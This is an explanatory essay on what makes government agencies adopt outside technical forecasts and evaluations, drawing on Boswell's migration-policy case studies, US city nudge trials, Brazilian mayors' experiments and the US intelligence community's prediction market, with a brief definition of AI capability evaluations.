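# What makes government agencies adopt outside technical forecasts and evaluations

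## What does it mean for an agency to adopt an outside forecast or evaluation?

Government agencies make many decisions that depend on technical questions, such as how much water will reach a reservoir next summer, whether a reactor is safe, or how far an epidemic will spread. Universities, companies, independent institutes and other parts of government have often already produced forecasts and test results that an agency could use. Agencies act on some of this work, cite some of it without acting on it, and ignore a good deal. They also pay for a lot of it. The political scientist Christina Boswell reports in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) that British civil service spending on policy-related research rose to around £1.4 billion in the early 2000s. Since the 1970s, researchers in a field usually called "knowledge utilisation" have tried to explain why some findings change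 what agencies do and others do not.

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. For example, *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005) discusses seasonal climate forecasts that had slightly better than even odds of correctly predicting whether temperature and rainfall across several American states would be at, above or below the monthly average.

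An evaluation is a judgement, by a stated method, of how well something works or what it can do. In 2005, for example, the German Interior Ministry asked for an evaluation of a law on housing ethnic German immigrants from central and eastern Europe, whom the government dispersed among the country's regions. Researchers spent a year and a half surveying the immigrants and the local authorities.

A forecast or evaluation is "outside" if the people who made it do not work for the agency that would use it. An outlook from federal climate scientists is therefore an outside forecast for a city water utility, even though both are public bodies. A report that an agency commissions from a university also counts as outside work. The prediction market that US intelligence agencies ran among their own staff is a borderline case, because a forecaster there might work for a different agency from the analyst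 writing the assessment.

Adoption, or uptake, is a lasting change in what an agency decides, or how it decides, because of an outside forecast or evaluation. An agency that follows a forecast once and forgets it the next year has not adopted it. An agency that now consults a forecast before every decision has changed how it decides, even if it sometimes overrules the forecast.

### Three kinds of use

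*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven things people mean when they say policymakers "use" research. Most later work distinguishes only three.

Instrumental use, the kind most people have in mind, occurs when a finding directly changes a decision. Weiss thought it was uncommon and mostly confined to narrow, low-level decisions. AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists the conditions she thought it requires. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Someone must have identified the missing information, and the research must supply it in terms that fit the choice. The findings must also be clear, well supported, on time, understood by officials, and acceptable to strong political interests. Even excellent research may not change a decision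 if one of these conditions is missing.

In conceptual use, a finding changes how officials understand a problem without settling a particular decision. Weiss called this "enlightenment" and believed that most social research reached policy this way, as ideas and ways of framing a question gradually spread among informed people. She saw a risk in this, because wrong generalisations spread in the same way as right ones. Conaway, who recommends an earlier Weiss article to educators, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

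An agency uses a finding symbolically when it cites the finding to justify a decision it has already made, or to look competent. Boswell gives a clear example in *Cultures of Knowledge Use in Policymaking* (2015), a chapter that builds on her 2009 book. In 2002 the British Treasury and the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to let asylum seekers take jobs. The Home Office, which ran asylum policy, objected that a right to work would attract economic migrants. In the dispute, it used a report it had commissioned from researchers at the University of Swansea on how social networks spread information about destination countries.

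The findings did not directly support the claim about jobs. A former official told Boswell how the department worked around this. In one paragraph of a document, the Home Office would say it had commissioned research on what draws asylum seekers to a country. In the next, it would say it was concerned that the right to work was such a draw. Readers were left to connect the two. The report did not change the Home Office's view and only strengthened its position against two other ministries.

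Boswell divides symbolic use into *substantiating* use, which supports a particular position, as in the quarrel over jobs, and *legitimising* use, which supports the agency's standing whatever position it takes. By her account, the German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees set up a research group in 2005 largely to support its own standing. The office's president wanted the group's work to appear on page three of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, while many of his officials saw little relevance in it.

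Symbolic use alone is not adoption, however often the agency cites the work. Conceptual use counts as adoption only when the new understanding lasts and changes how the agency makes decisions, which is hard to establish from outside the agency.

### From receiving a report to changing a decision

Use is also a matter of degree. Knott and Wildavsky (1980), in *If Dissemination is the Solution, What is the Problem?*, proposed a ladder of seven stages that later researchers have borrowed and modified:

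1. Reception: the report reaches the agency.
2. Cognition: officials read and understand it.
3. Reference: it changes the way they see the problem.
4. Effort: they try to get the agency to act on it.
5. Adoption: the agency makes a decision that follows the finding.
6. Implementation: the agency carries the decision out.
7. Impact: the decision has the effect that people hoped for.

"Adoption" in this scheme covers a single decision, so it is a narrower thing than lasting change.

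Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, used a modified six-stage version to ask Canadian social scientists what had happened to their research over the previous five years. Of 1,229 respondents, 361 (29 percent) did not pass their results to practitioners even "sometimes". The research of another 68 failed at the stage of being read and understood, and that of 170 more at the stage of being cited. In all, 412 (33 percent) said that practitioners had at least sometimes applied their work.

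These numbers probably overstate how much the research was used, because researchers were reporting what other people did with their work, and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to pass a stage. The survey is more useful for showing that different factors matter at different stages. Contacts such as committee work and informal meetings were associated with a higher chance that results reached practitioners and, more weakly, that practitioners read them, but had no detectable association with later stages. A study that counts only delivered reports, or only final decisions, would miss this difference between stages.

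The ladder's weakness is that it assumes people climb it in order. The Home Office could cite the Swansea report even if the findings had changed nobody's mind. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, object more generally to the picture of a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. They argue that this picture leaves too little room for conceptual use. The stages are still useful for identifying where a particular report stopped progressing, as long as nobody treats them as a description of how officials think.

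### How researchers measure adoption

Citations are the easiest sign of a report's influence to count, but they are unreliable. A count would include the Swansea report, which did not change the department's view, and could miss a report that did change someone's view. Another Home Office study, on how asylum seekers choose a country, contradicted the prevailing belief in the department that asylum legislation had a major effect on the choice. One official told Boswell that the study had influenced his thinking and the advice he gave soon afterwards, but he could not swear that he and his colleagues had ever referred to it directly.

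Changed procedures are better evidence of adoption, because a new form or manual can outlast the official who introduced it. In 2004 the Home Office moved its immigration researchers closer to the officials they served. Each proposed study now needed a record of its aims, expected outcome, timetable and purpose, which reviewers and a quality board examined. These were institutional changes, but they governed which studies the department ordered and are weak evidence of whether its decisions followed the results. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, also warns that an organisation's formal structure often differs substantially from the beliefs and habits that guide its staff. A search for new procedures will overlook most conceptual use, which may never be written into a manual.

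The remaining option is to ask officials. Amara and colleagues surveyed 833 officials about their use of university research and found that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant part at the same time, with large differences between policy fields. Such surveys can detect influence that documents don't record, but officials may describe themselves as they would like to be. Rayner and colleagues cite a series of older studies in which decision-makers expressed generally positive attitudes toward scientific information but rarely acted on it directly.

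The answer also depends on which official one asks. In 2002 the European Commission set up the European Migration Network to supply research and data on immigration and asylum. The officials who ran it told Boswell that the network contributed to policy, but few of their colleagues in the same directorate, including those who drafted the policy, knew of its studies.

Because each measure is weak alone, Boswell looks at an agency's overall pattern of behaviour. If the agency uses research instrumentally, its research programme should follow its performance targets, its decision-makers should take a close interest in results, and it should care little about publicity. If it wants legitimacy, its decision-makers will have loose ties to researchers, and it will publicise the research widely. If it wants evidence for its side of a current dispute, it will choose topics that match the points in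 dispute and publicise the results selectively. These signs can overlap, but they are harder to fake than a citation.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

So far the question has been what agencies do with a finding. A related line of work asks what officials need to see in the finding first. David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, argued that information is more likely to influence action when the people concerned regard it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information rests on technically adequate evidence and argument. It is salient if it bears on the decision that the user actually faces, at the time the user faces it. Legitimacy in their sense concerns the process: the producers dealt fairly with the parties involved and respected their differing interests and values. (Boswell's "legitimising" use is a different idea, about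 the standing of the agency.)

The German housing study was credible but only partly salient. The Interior Ministry wanted it because opponents had challenged the dispersal policy on constitutional grounds. Officials thought well of the 200-page report, though a much shorter one would have been enough. The report did not directly answer the underlying question of how dispersal affected the immigrants' social integration. Poor timing can also make a study less salient. The European Migration Network planned to finish a study of voluntary return in November 2006, several months after the ministers' discussions it might have informed.

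Cash and colleagues also stressed that efforts to strengthen one of the three qualities often weaken another. The Network faced this trade-off early. The Commission first wanted independent, well-regarded researchers under a scientific coordinator, which would have helped credibility. But national interior ministries wanted control over sensitive information, so they insisted on choosing their own representatives, mostly officials. The Commission gave way, which probably made the Network more acceptable to the governments whose agreement the Commission needed, but somewhat less scientifically independent.

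### Why agencies gather information at all

People who discuss "barriers" to the use of evidence usually assume that officials search for information, compare the options and select the best. On this view, an agency ignores a forecast because of some fault in the forecast or its delivery, such as being inaccurate, late or hard to read. Rayner and colleagues note that the view rests on two assumptions, that individuals always try to make the most efficient decision and that an organisation chooses as a person does. They add that Herbert Simon won a Nobel prize for undermining the first assumption and Kenneth Arrow won one for undermining the second.

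Martha Feldman and James March offered a different explanation in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). They noted that organisations collect information and do not look at it, ask for more before they have used what they have, and gather some of it after the decision. These habits make more sense if organisations gather information partly to display competence, and not only to help them choose. Modern societies expect decisions to rest on reasons and evidence, so an official who commissions a study appears responsible, whether or not the study affects anything. Critics will also punish an official more readily for lacking a fact that turned out to matter than for collecting ten that did not.

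The two views have different implications for anyone offering a forecast. If agencies want to decide well, they should make more use of a forecast that is more accurate or clearer. If they want to look competent, they may welcome the forecast, pay for it and publicise it without changing how they decide.

Boswell's case study of the Commission fits the second view fairly well. She writes in *The European Commission* (2009) that the directorate she studied was largely screened from the effects of its policies on society, and so drew its authority more from its statements and decisions than from results. It sent out glossy brochures about a network whose studies few of its own staff knew. But she chose this directorate because the conditions favoured symbolic use, and she relied on nine interviews, ten questionnaires and three meetings. Her evidence is enough to establish that such behaviour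 occurs, but not how common it is.

The Home Office is partly a counterexample. It launched its immigration research programme in 2000 under heavy pressure to meet performance targets, and within a few years its officials were complaining that the research did not help them. Those complaints led to the reorganisation of 2004. Officials would have had little reason to complain if they had valued research only for appearances. But the same department also produced the paragraphs about the right to work, so its record does not fully support either view. Agencies seem to want both useful research and the appearance of relying on research, in proportions that vary with what others judge them on.

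### AI capability evaluations

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Testers give the system tasks with a clear measure of success, such as breaking into a practice computer network or completing a long piece of work unaided, and record how often it succeeds. The companies that build the systems run many of these tests. So do third-party evaluators such as METR, which belong to neither the developer nor the government, and government bodies such as CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. For a defence or health ministry, all of these tests are outside work, even those run by its own government's institute. The results describe what a system did under test conditions, so an official who wants to know what people will do with it, or what next year's systems will be able to do, still needs a forecast.

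### Conditions that may decide uptake

- Quality: more accurate forecasts and better-supported findings may win more use.
- Agency culture: careers and habits may reward or punish reliance on outsiders.
- Routines: outside work may need a place in an established procedure, manual or recurring document.
- In-house expertise: staff may need to know a good deal already before they can recognise, understand and apply what others have found.
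- Ties to researchers: regular contact may build trust and make the work more relevant.
- Political openings: a crisis or a change of government may make officials receptive for a short time.
- Legal duties: a statute may oblige an agency to obtain, consider or follow an outside judgement.

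## Are more accurate or better-supported findings adopted more often?

Even an agency that used information only to choose well would not respond to every improvement in a forecast. The cost-loss rule explains why. Under this rule, an agency should take a precaution when

p > C/L

where p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of the precaution, and L is the loss it would prevent. Taking the precaution costs C for certain. Going without it costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking whenever C is less than pL.

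Suppose that a riverside town can put up temporary barriers in weeks when the water is high. A flood without barriers costs $1 million, and one high-water week in ten brings a flood. A weak forecast puts the chance of flooding at 5 percent in half of these weeks and 15 percent in the other half. A sharp forecast puts it at 40 percent in one week out of five and 2.5 percent in the rest. Both forecasts average out to the true rate of 10 percent, but the sharp one separates dangerous weeks from safe ones much better. Whether this matters depends on the price of the barriers:

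| Cost of barriers | Threshold (C/L) | No forecast | Weak forecast | Sharp forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2% | Always protect | Always protect | Always protect |
| $200,000 | 20% | Never protect | Never protect | Protect in the 40% weeks |
| $500,000 | 50% | Never protect | Never protect | Never protect |

If the barriers cost $200,000, a town without a forecast never puts them up and loses an average of $100,000 per high-water week. The weak forecast doesn't help, because 15 percent is below the threshold. With the sharp forecast, the town's average costs per high-water week are $40,000 for barriers and $20,000 for floods that happen when the barriers are down, so it saves $40,000 per week.

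At the other two prices, even the sharp forecast doesn't change the town's decision. A perfect forecast would still save money in both cases, but no forecast can help a town that has no barriers or hears the forecast too late to put them up. A more accurate forecast is useful only if it moves some probabilities across the threshold and the agency can act on it, so an agency may have good reason to ignore an improved forecast. An official who expects to be blamed for putting up barriers needlessly may also treat C as larger than it is for the town.

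By the same reasoning, almost any expected benefit is enough to justify a change that costs almost nothing. The prediction is therefore that a city will adopt new wording for one of its letters when it learns that the wording makes the letter work better.

### Seventy-three trials in US cities

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, checked whether cities adopt better-supported findings more often. They followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. This "nudge unit" uses behavioural science to improve government services, mostly through small changes to letters, postcards, emails and text messages. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines received the city's usual letter and others, chosen at random, a simpler one. The team compared how many in each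 group paid within three months. Across all the trials, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 percent.

Conditions for adoption were unusually good. City staff helped design the messages, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. The evidence came from each city's own residents, and the nudge unit presented it in a short, non-technical report.

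Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved what it had sent since its trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it at any time after the trial, which is a looser standard than lasting change. Cities had adopted 20 of the 73, or 27 percent.

The strength of the evidence barely predicted whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 10 of the 33 nudges (30 percent) that had produced a statistically significant improvement, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance. They adopted 6 of the 24 (25 percent) with a positive but insignificant effect, and 4 of the 16 (25 percent) with no effect or a negative one. In a policy brief that shares the article's title, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare these rates with the predictions of 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff, government workers and others, who had expected 47, 23 and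 11 percent.

Larger effects may have made adoption somewhat more likely. Adoption rose from 17 percent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent in the third with the largest. This difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 73 trials could easily miss a real difference of that size. Adoption was also somewhat more common in larger cities and in departments that still employed someone who had worked on the trial (33 percent, against 19 percent where everyone had left), but neither difference was statistically significant.

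By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a message the city was already sending. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 nudges in existing communications (67 percent) and only 6 of the 52 in communications created for the trial (12 percent). Two of the new communications had improved results by more than 20 percentage points, and the cities stopped sending both.

The experts predicted the direction of this difference correctly but underestimated its size. On average, they predicted adoption rates of 41 percent for existing communications and 30 percent for new ones, a gap of 11 points. The actual gap was 55 points. Government workers came closer, predicting a gap of 22 points.

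### Inertia or cost?

DellaVigna and colleagues found that the gap in adoption between existing and new messages was nearly identical for electronic and paper messages. This suggests that money is not the main reason for the gap. A city has already budgeted for the letters it sends every year but has to find funds for a new one. Emails and text messages cost almost nothing to send, so the gap should be smaller for them if money were the main reason.

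The gap was just as large when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so it probably doesn't arise because well-run governments both send more letters and make better use of evidence. It was still about 60 points after they controlled for policy area, staff seniority and several other factors. Nobody assigned the trials at random to new or existing messages, so a hidden difference between them could still explain part of the gap. Differences in enthusiasm probably don't explain it, because a trial of a new message takes more work to set up, and the officials who agreed to one were presumably more hopeful about it.

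The researchers' preferred explanation is organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its staff and procedures are already set up to do. To send an improved letter, a city has to decide whether to send anything and what to write. For an annual tax mailing, the city made the first decision years ago, and someone only has to change the text. When a city tests a letter it did not already send, no one is responsible for sending it again after the trial. The follow-up data fit this explanation, because cities that did not adopt a new communication were sending nothing, rather than a version with different wording.

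Inertia may also explain why the strength of the evidence seemed to matter so little. The article's percentages and totals imply the following adoption counts:

| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing communication | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| New communication | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

When a city was already sending the message, it adopted the tested change after 90 percent of trials that found a statistically significant improvement and 45 percent of those that didn't. When the message was new, cities almost never adopted it, even after a significant improvement. Most trials tested new messages, so the overall figures don't show how cities responded to evidence about existing ones. Only 21 trials involved existing messages, and adoption in those trials followed statistical significance more closely than the size of the effect.

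The losses from inertia were large. If the cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, and the effects had lasted, the average improvement across the trials would have been 2.70 percentage points. The nudges they adopted yielded 0.89 points, about a third as much.

Some officials said that a trial had also influenced their city less directly, by leading it to use similar wording elsewhere or run further trials of its own. This kind of influence, which is close to conceptual use, was more common after trials with significant results. It was no more common when the original message predated the trial. The finding is tentative because it depends on what officials happened to mention.

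DellaVigna and colleagues also asked officials which of seven kinds of help would do most to get a successful nudge adopted. Some respondents came from cities that had not adopted an effective nudge, and others from cities outside the study. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, ahead of money, staff and training, and rated reminders and stronger evidence as least helpful. One respondent explained that evaluation came on top of employees' regular jobs, so they dropped it unless their manager expected it. These answers fit the inertia explanation, but they are opinions, and the experts' poor predictions are a reason not to rely too heavily on opinions about barriers.

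### Brazilian mayors and the value of a finding

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on what happens when officials receive evidence they have not seen before, which the American study barely addresses. The experiments were conducted with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, an association of local governments.

The first experiment involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors, at the association's meetings. Each official estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, and told them only where it took place and how many children took part. Officials bid using tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States.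 They bid an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99 percent bid at least one. They bid about 9 percent more for the larger studies, but no more for studies from developing countries.

Most participants then received the result whatever they had bid, and estimated the programme's effect again. The researchers described the change with a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × study result

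On average, officials moved about one-third of the way from their original estimate to the study's finding. An official who had expected an effect of 0.4 and learned of a study that found 0.1 would move to about 0.3. Responses varied considerably, and 28 percent of officials did not change their recorded estimate. Some of them may have changed their minds too slightly to register, because the experiment recorded beliefs only in steps of 0.1.

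Officials gave larger studies more weight, though probably less than they deserved. A Bayesian, meaning someone who weights old beliefs and new evidence by how precise each is, would use

w = V(old) / (V(old) + V(study))

where V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. If a study's variance depends only on its sample size, then the ratio w/(1 − w) should grow in proportion to the number of participants. The Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, but the ratio was only 1.8 times as high. The American studies showed a similar shortfall.

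In the second experiment, the researchers looked at what municipalities did. From a sample of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016, they randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on trials of reminder letters to taxpayers, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

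Attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a baseline rate of 31.7 percent among municipalities whose mayors were not invited. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. An invitation raised use by about 4 points on average, because most invited mayors did not attend.

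Hjort and colleagues point out that the session did more than report results. Some mayors may have learned there that such letters existed, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. But attendance also made mayors' and municipal tax officials' beliefs about the letters' effect more accurate, so at least some of the information reached the people who would have to act on it.

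### How officials misread evidence

Officials can take evidence seriously and still interpret it badly. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video call. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level staff in government agencies, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, then saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected. Some results had narrow confidence intervals (the range of effects consistent with the data) and some had wide ones.

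Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after equally surprising bad news. They also paid less attention to the width of the confidence intervals than a Bayesian would. Both patterns varied with the method of analysis, and the evidence on confidence intervals was weaker. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but began with higher and more confident expectations. The two groups did not differ detectably in how they updated their beliefs.

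Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases would affect someone who read six studies of one programme. That person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The person would also be too confident, with a range of plausible effects about 31 percent narrower than the Bayesian's.

Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among Brazilian officials, although their test was imprecise for the large studies. The two teams agree that officials underreact to differences in precision, so officials may barely notice when a forecast's range of error is narrowed. Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study responded more to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Training officials in statistics might also help.

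Participants underreacted to precision but did not ignore it. In another part of the study, they divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Seeing larger estimated effects of cash transfers increased the share participants gave to them by 7.1 percentage points, and seeing wider confidence intervals reduced it by 8.4 points.

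### Reconciling the results

Evidence changed officials' beliefs and apparently their actions in Brazil, while the strength of the evidence had little visible effect on adoption in the US cities. These results conflict less than they first appear to.

Most of the evidence that officials respond to findings concerns their beliefs, often measured only minutes after they see the findings. On Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, a change in how officials see a problem is two rungs below a decision. The American cities mostly dropped nudges after that stage. Years later, city staff correctly remembered the results of 14 of the 15 trials whose results they mentioned.

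Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about the evidence with mayors who did not. Everyone at the session heard the same findings, so the experiment cannot show whether stronger findings would have persuaded more mayors. In the American study, by contrast, every city received its results, and only the strength of those results differed. Telling officials about an effective policy could therefore increase adoption even if stronger evidence added little.

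The Brazilian and American adoption rates are closer than they look. About 68 percent of the Brazilian municipalities would not have sent reminders without the session. If attending led another 10 percent of the municipalities to start, then roughly 15 percent of that 68 percent started because of the session. This estimate is rough, since the mayors who chose to attend may have differed from the rest, but it is not far from the 12 percent of new communications that American cities kept. In both countries, most governments that would have had to start sending something did not.

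DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data to look for inertia directly. In their main model, the session led about 42 percent of municipalities that already sent a letter to add the recommended wording, while its effect on those that sent no letter was about 3 percent. The first figure is very imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well, so this is weak evidence of inertia.

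Officials' rank may also have mattered. Brazilian mayors can order their staff to send a letter, and American officials said they most needed priority from decision-makers. But American trials with a department head or other senior official on the team were not detectably more likely to end in adoption. A senior official's involvement may not be enough if following up isn't part of anyone's job.

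### From letters to technical forecasts

None of these experiments gave agencies forecasts of differing accuracy and then recorded which ones they used, so any conclusion drawn from the experiments about technical forecasts is an inference.

Accuracy should matter more for many forecasts than it did for letters. A poorly worded reminder does little harm, so a city can reasonably adopt new wording on weak evidence. A water manager who releases water from a reservoir because of a bad forecast may not be able to replace it before summer. Officials facing that risk have good reason to ask for evidence that past forecasts were accurate, and water managers do complain that seasonal forecasts are unreliable. They might be applying the cost-loss rule correctly or making excuses for not changing their practices, and we can't tell which from the experiments on letters.

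Forecasts are also harder to keep using. Once someone has changed a letter's template, the improvement continues without further attention. A forecast has new numbers each time, and someone has to read them, judge what they mean for the current decision, and sometimes defend an unpopular choice. The cities' adoption rate of 27 percent was for cheap, uncontroversial changes that their own staff had helped to design, so an outside forecaster should probably expect a lower rate.

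The advantage of using an existing channel seems more likely to carry over to forecasts. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study by Kremer and colleagues of 41 development projects funded by the US government. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to reach a large scale as those that had to build one, although they may also have been cheaper. For a forecast, the existing channel would be a document or calculation that staff already produce. Replacing one figure in a monthly reservoir plan with a better one is like rewording an existing letter, and accuracy could then make a real difference to whether the agency accepts it. If using the forecast requires a new meeting or a new post, the agency may drop even a very accurate one, as cities did with the letters they stopped sending.

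## Why did US intelligence agencies make so little use of crowd forecasts?

Between 2010 and 2020, the US intelligence agencies paid for two systems that combined many people's judgements into forecasts of world events, but analysts hardly ever cited either one. This case is more relevant to technical forecasting than the city letters are.

### How a crowd produces a probability

A prediction market combines judgements through trade. Suppose an option pays 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by the end of the year and nothing if it doesn't, and the option now trades at 60 points. An analyst who thinks the chance of a test is 80 percent expects the option to pay 80 points on average, so she buys, and her purchase pushes the price up. A colleague who thinks the chance is 40 percent sells, which pushes it down. If buying and selling balance at 60 points, the crowd's estimate is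 about 60 percent. People who trade well accumulate points, which gives them more influence over later prices.

In a prediction poll, participants state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them into a single number, with no supporting argument. If three people answer 50, 60 and 80 percent, the plain average is 63 percent. If the person who said 80 has a much better record and their answer counts double, the average rises to 67.5 percent.

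### The market and the tournament

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled a controversial market of its own. An office under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, set up the new market with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds their research. Employees and contractors with top-secret clearance traded in points, because real money might have created conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

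IARPA also paid for a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), held from 2010 to 2015. Groups of outside researchers competed to find the best way to combine answers to prediction polls. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The project trained its forecasters to counter common biases and to consider how often similar events had happened before. It also put them in teams and gave extra weight to the forecasts of the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

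*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the project beat the classified market by 25 to 30 percent. The figure comes from an interview with Tetlock, who was not a neutral judge.

Few of these forecasts reached the agencies' reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed officials who knew the two programmes. One estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments had cited the market over its lifetime. None knew of any attempt to put results from prediction polls into a finished report. The agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training module among their analysts. They already trained analysts, so using the module required no new platform and no change to the reports.

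### The missing transition partner

The market never found a lasting transition partner, an office that would fund, run and use it after the research phase. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, at first agreed to bring the market's forecasts into intelligence analysis, but it later handed management of the programme back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a mature system lay outside their mandate to research and develop new techniques. No other office took over the market, and the funding ran out in 2020.

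Each decision is understandable on its own. A research agency that keeps running everything it has developed will have less money for new research, and a body that writes assessments may not want to manage a trading platform. But two officials told Samotin and colleagues that no agency is responsible for introducing analytic tools across the whole intelligence community. When both bodies declined to run the platform, nobody else had a duty to consider doing so.

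People in defence research call this gap between development and regular use the "valley of death". Ciocca and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to that report, the gap exists because the offices that buy technology want a more finished product than research offices are willing to fund. The prediction market had a slightly different problem. It had already been working for years, but no one was responsible for it. The same was true of the new letters that American cities tested and then stopped sending.

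The missing partner explains why the market closed, but it doesn't explain as well why analysts ignored the market while it was open and they could look up its prices on their own network.

### What officials said

Samotin and colleagues conducted their 25 interviews between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had held posts ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and half had spent 12 years or more in government. The team drew up five possible explanations for the neglect of crowd forecasts, based on earlier research on technology, risk and bureaucracy. They then recorded which explanations each person's answers supported, an average of 1.8 per interviewee.

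| Explanation | Share of interviewees | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Using the forecasts did nothing for an analyst's career, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Analysts and decision-makers did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
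| Opacity | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The team found its interviewees through forecasting projects, academic contacts and personal recommendations, so they may not be typical of intelligence staff. The wording of the main question matters more. The percentages are based mainly on answers about the best way to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent. The researchers did not ask directly why the market had gone unused. People asked how to make an initiative permanent will naturally talk about sponsors and budgets. The researchers also counted calls for a senior "champion" under lack of interest, although an official could recommend a champion without thinking that decision-makers were uninterested in probabilities.

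The 8 percent figure probably understates how much opacity matters. When the team asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and some also wanted to know who the forecasters were and what expertise they had. They would presumably hesitate to rely on a forecast that came without this information.

### Was the market more accurate?

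Samotin and colleagues found it surprising that agencies neglected crowd forecasts, since these were often more accurate than traditional analysis. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) provides the main evidence for the prediction market's accuracy. IARPA funded the research.

Such a comparison is difficult because intelligence reports usually express forecasts in words. Stastny and Lehner took 41 well-regarded reports and turned 99 of their statements into questions on the market. Five experienced analysts who did not trade on the market read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market gave a probability of 70 percent to what actually happened, compared with 58 percent for the analysts' readings of the reports.

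The traders had seen news that came out after the reports were written, which could have given them an unfair advantage. But the market's lead was smallest on the questions posted longest after the report came out, when the traders had the most extra news. The lead also persisted when the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events. The extra news therefore seems to explain only part of the lead.

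Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, raised a more serious objection. Before reading each report, the five analysts wrote down their own forecasts. Their estimates of what the reports implied were strongly correlated with these personal forecasts (r = 0.52), so the analysts may have read their own opinions into the reports. In Mandel's view, the study had in effect compared the market with five individual analysts.

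He also found that the analysts' personal forecasts, made alone, were about as good as the market's. He measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The market scored 0.188, the analysts' first personal forecasts 0.194, and their readings of the reports 0.252. The market and the personal forecasts nearly tied on this measure, but by the simple gap between probability and outcome, which Stastny and Lehner used, the personal forecasts were further off (0.371 against 0.302). The Brier score is usually the better guide, because forecasters can't expect to improve it by exaggerating their confidence.

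The market was not very accurate in absolute terms either. Stastny and Lehner's figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering "zero percent" to every question would have earned a Brier score of about 0.18, slightly better than the market's. Those answers would have given no warning of the 18 events that did happen, but the comparison shows how low a standard the reports set. In the 15 cases where the market gave an event a 60 to 80 percent chance, the event happened only 4 times.

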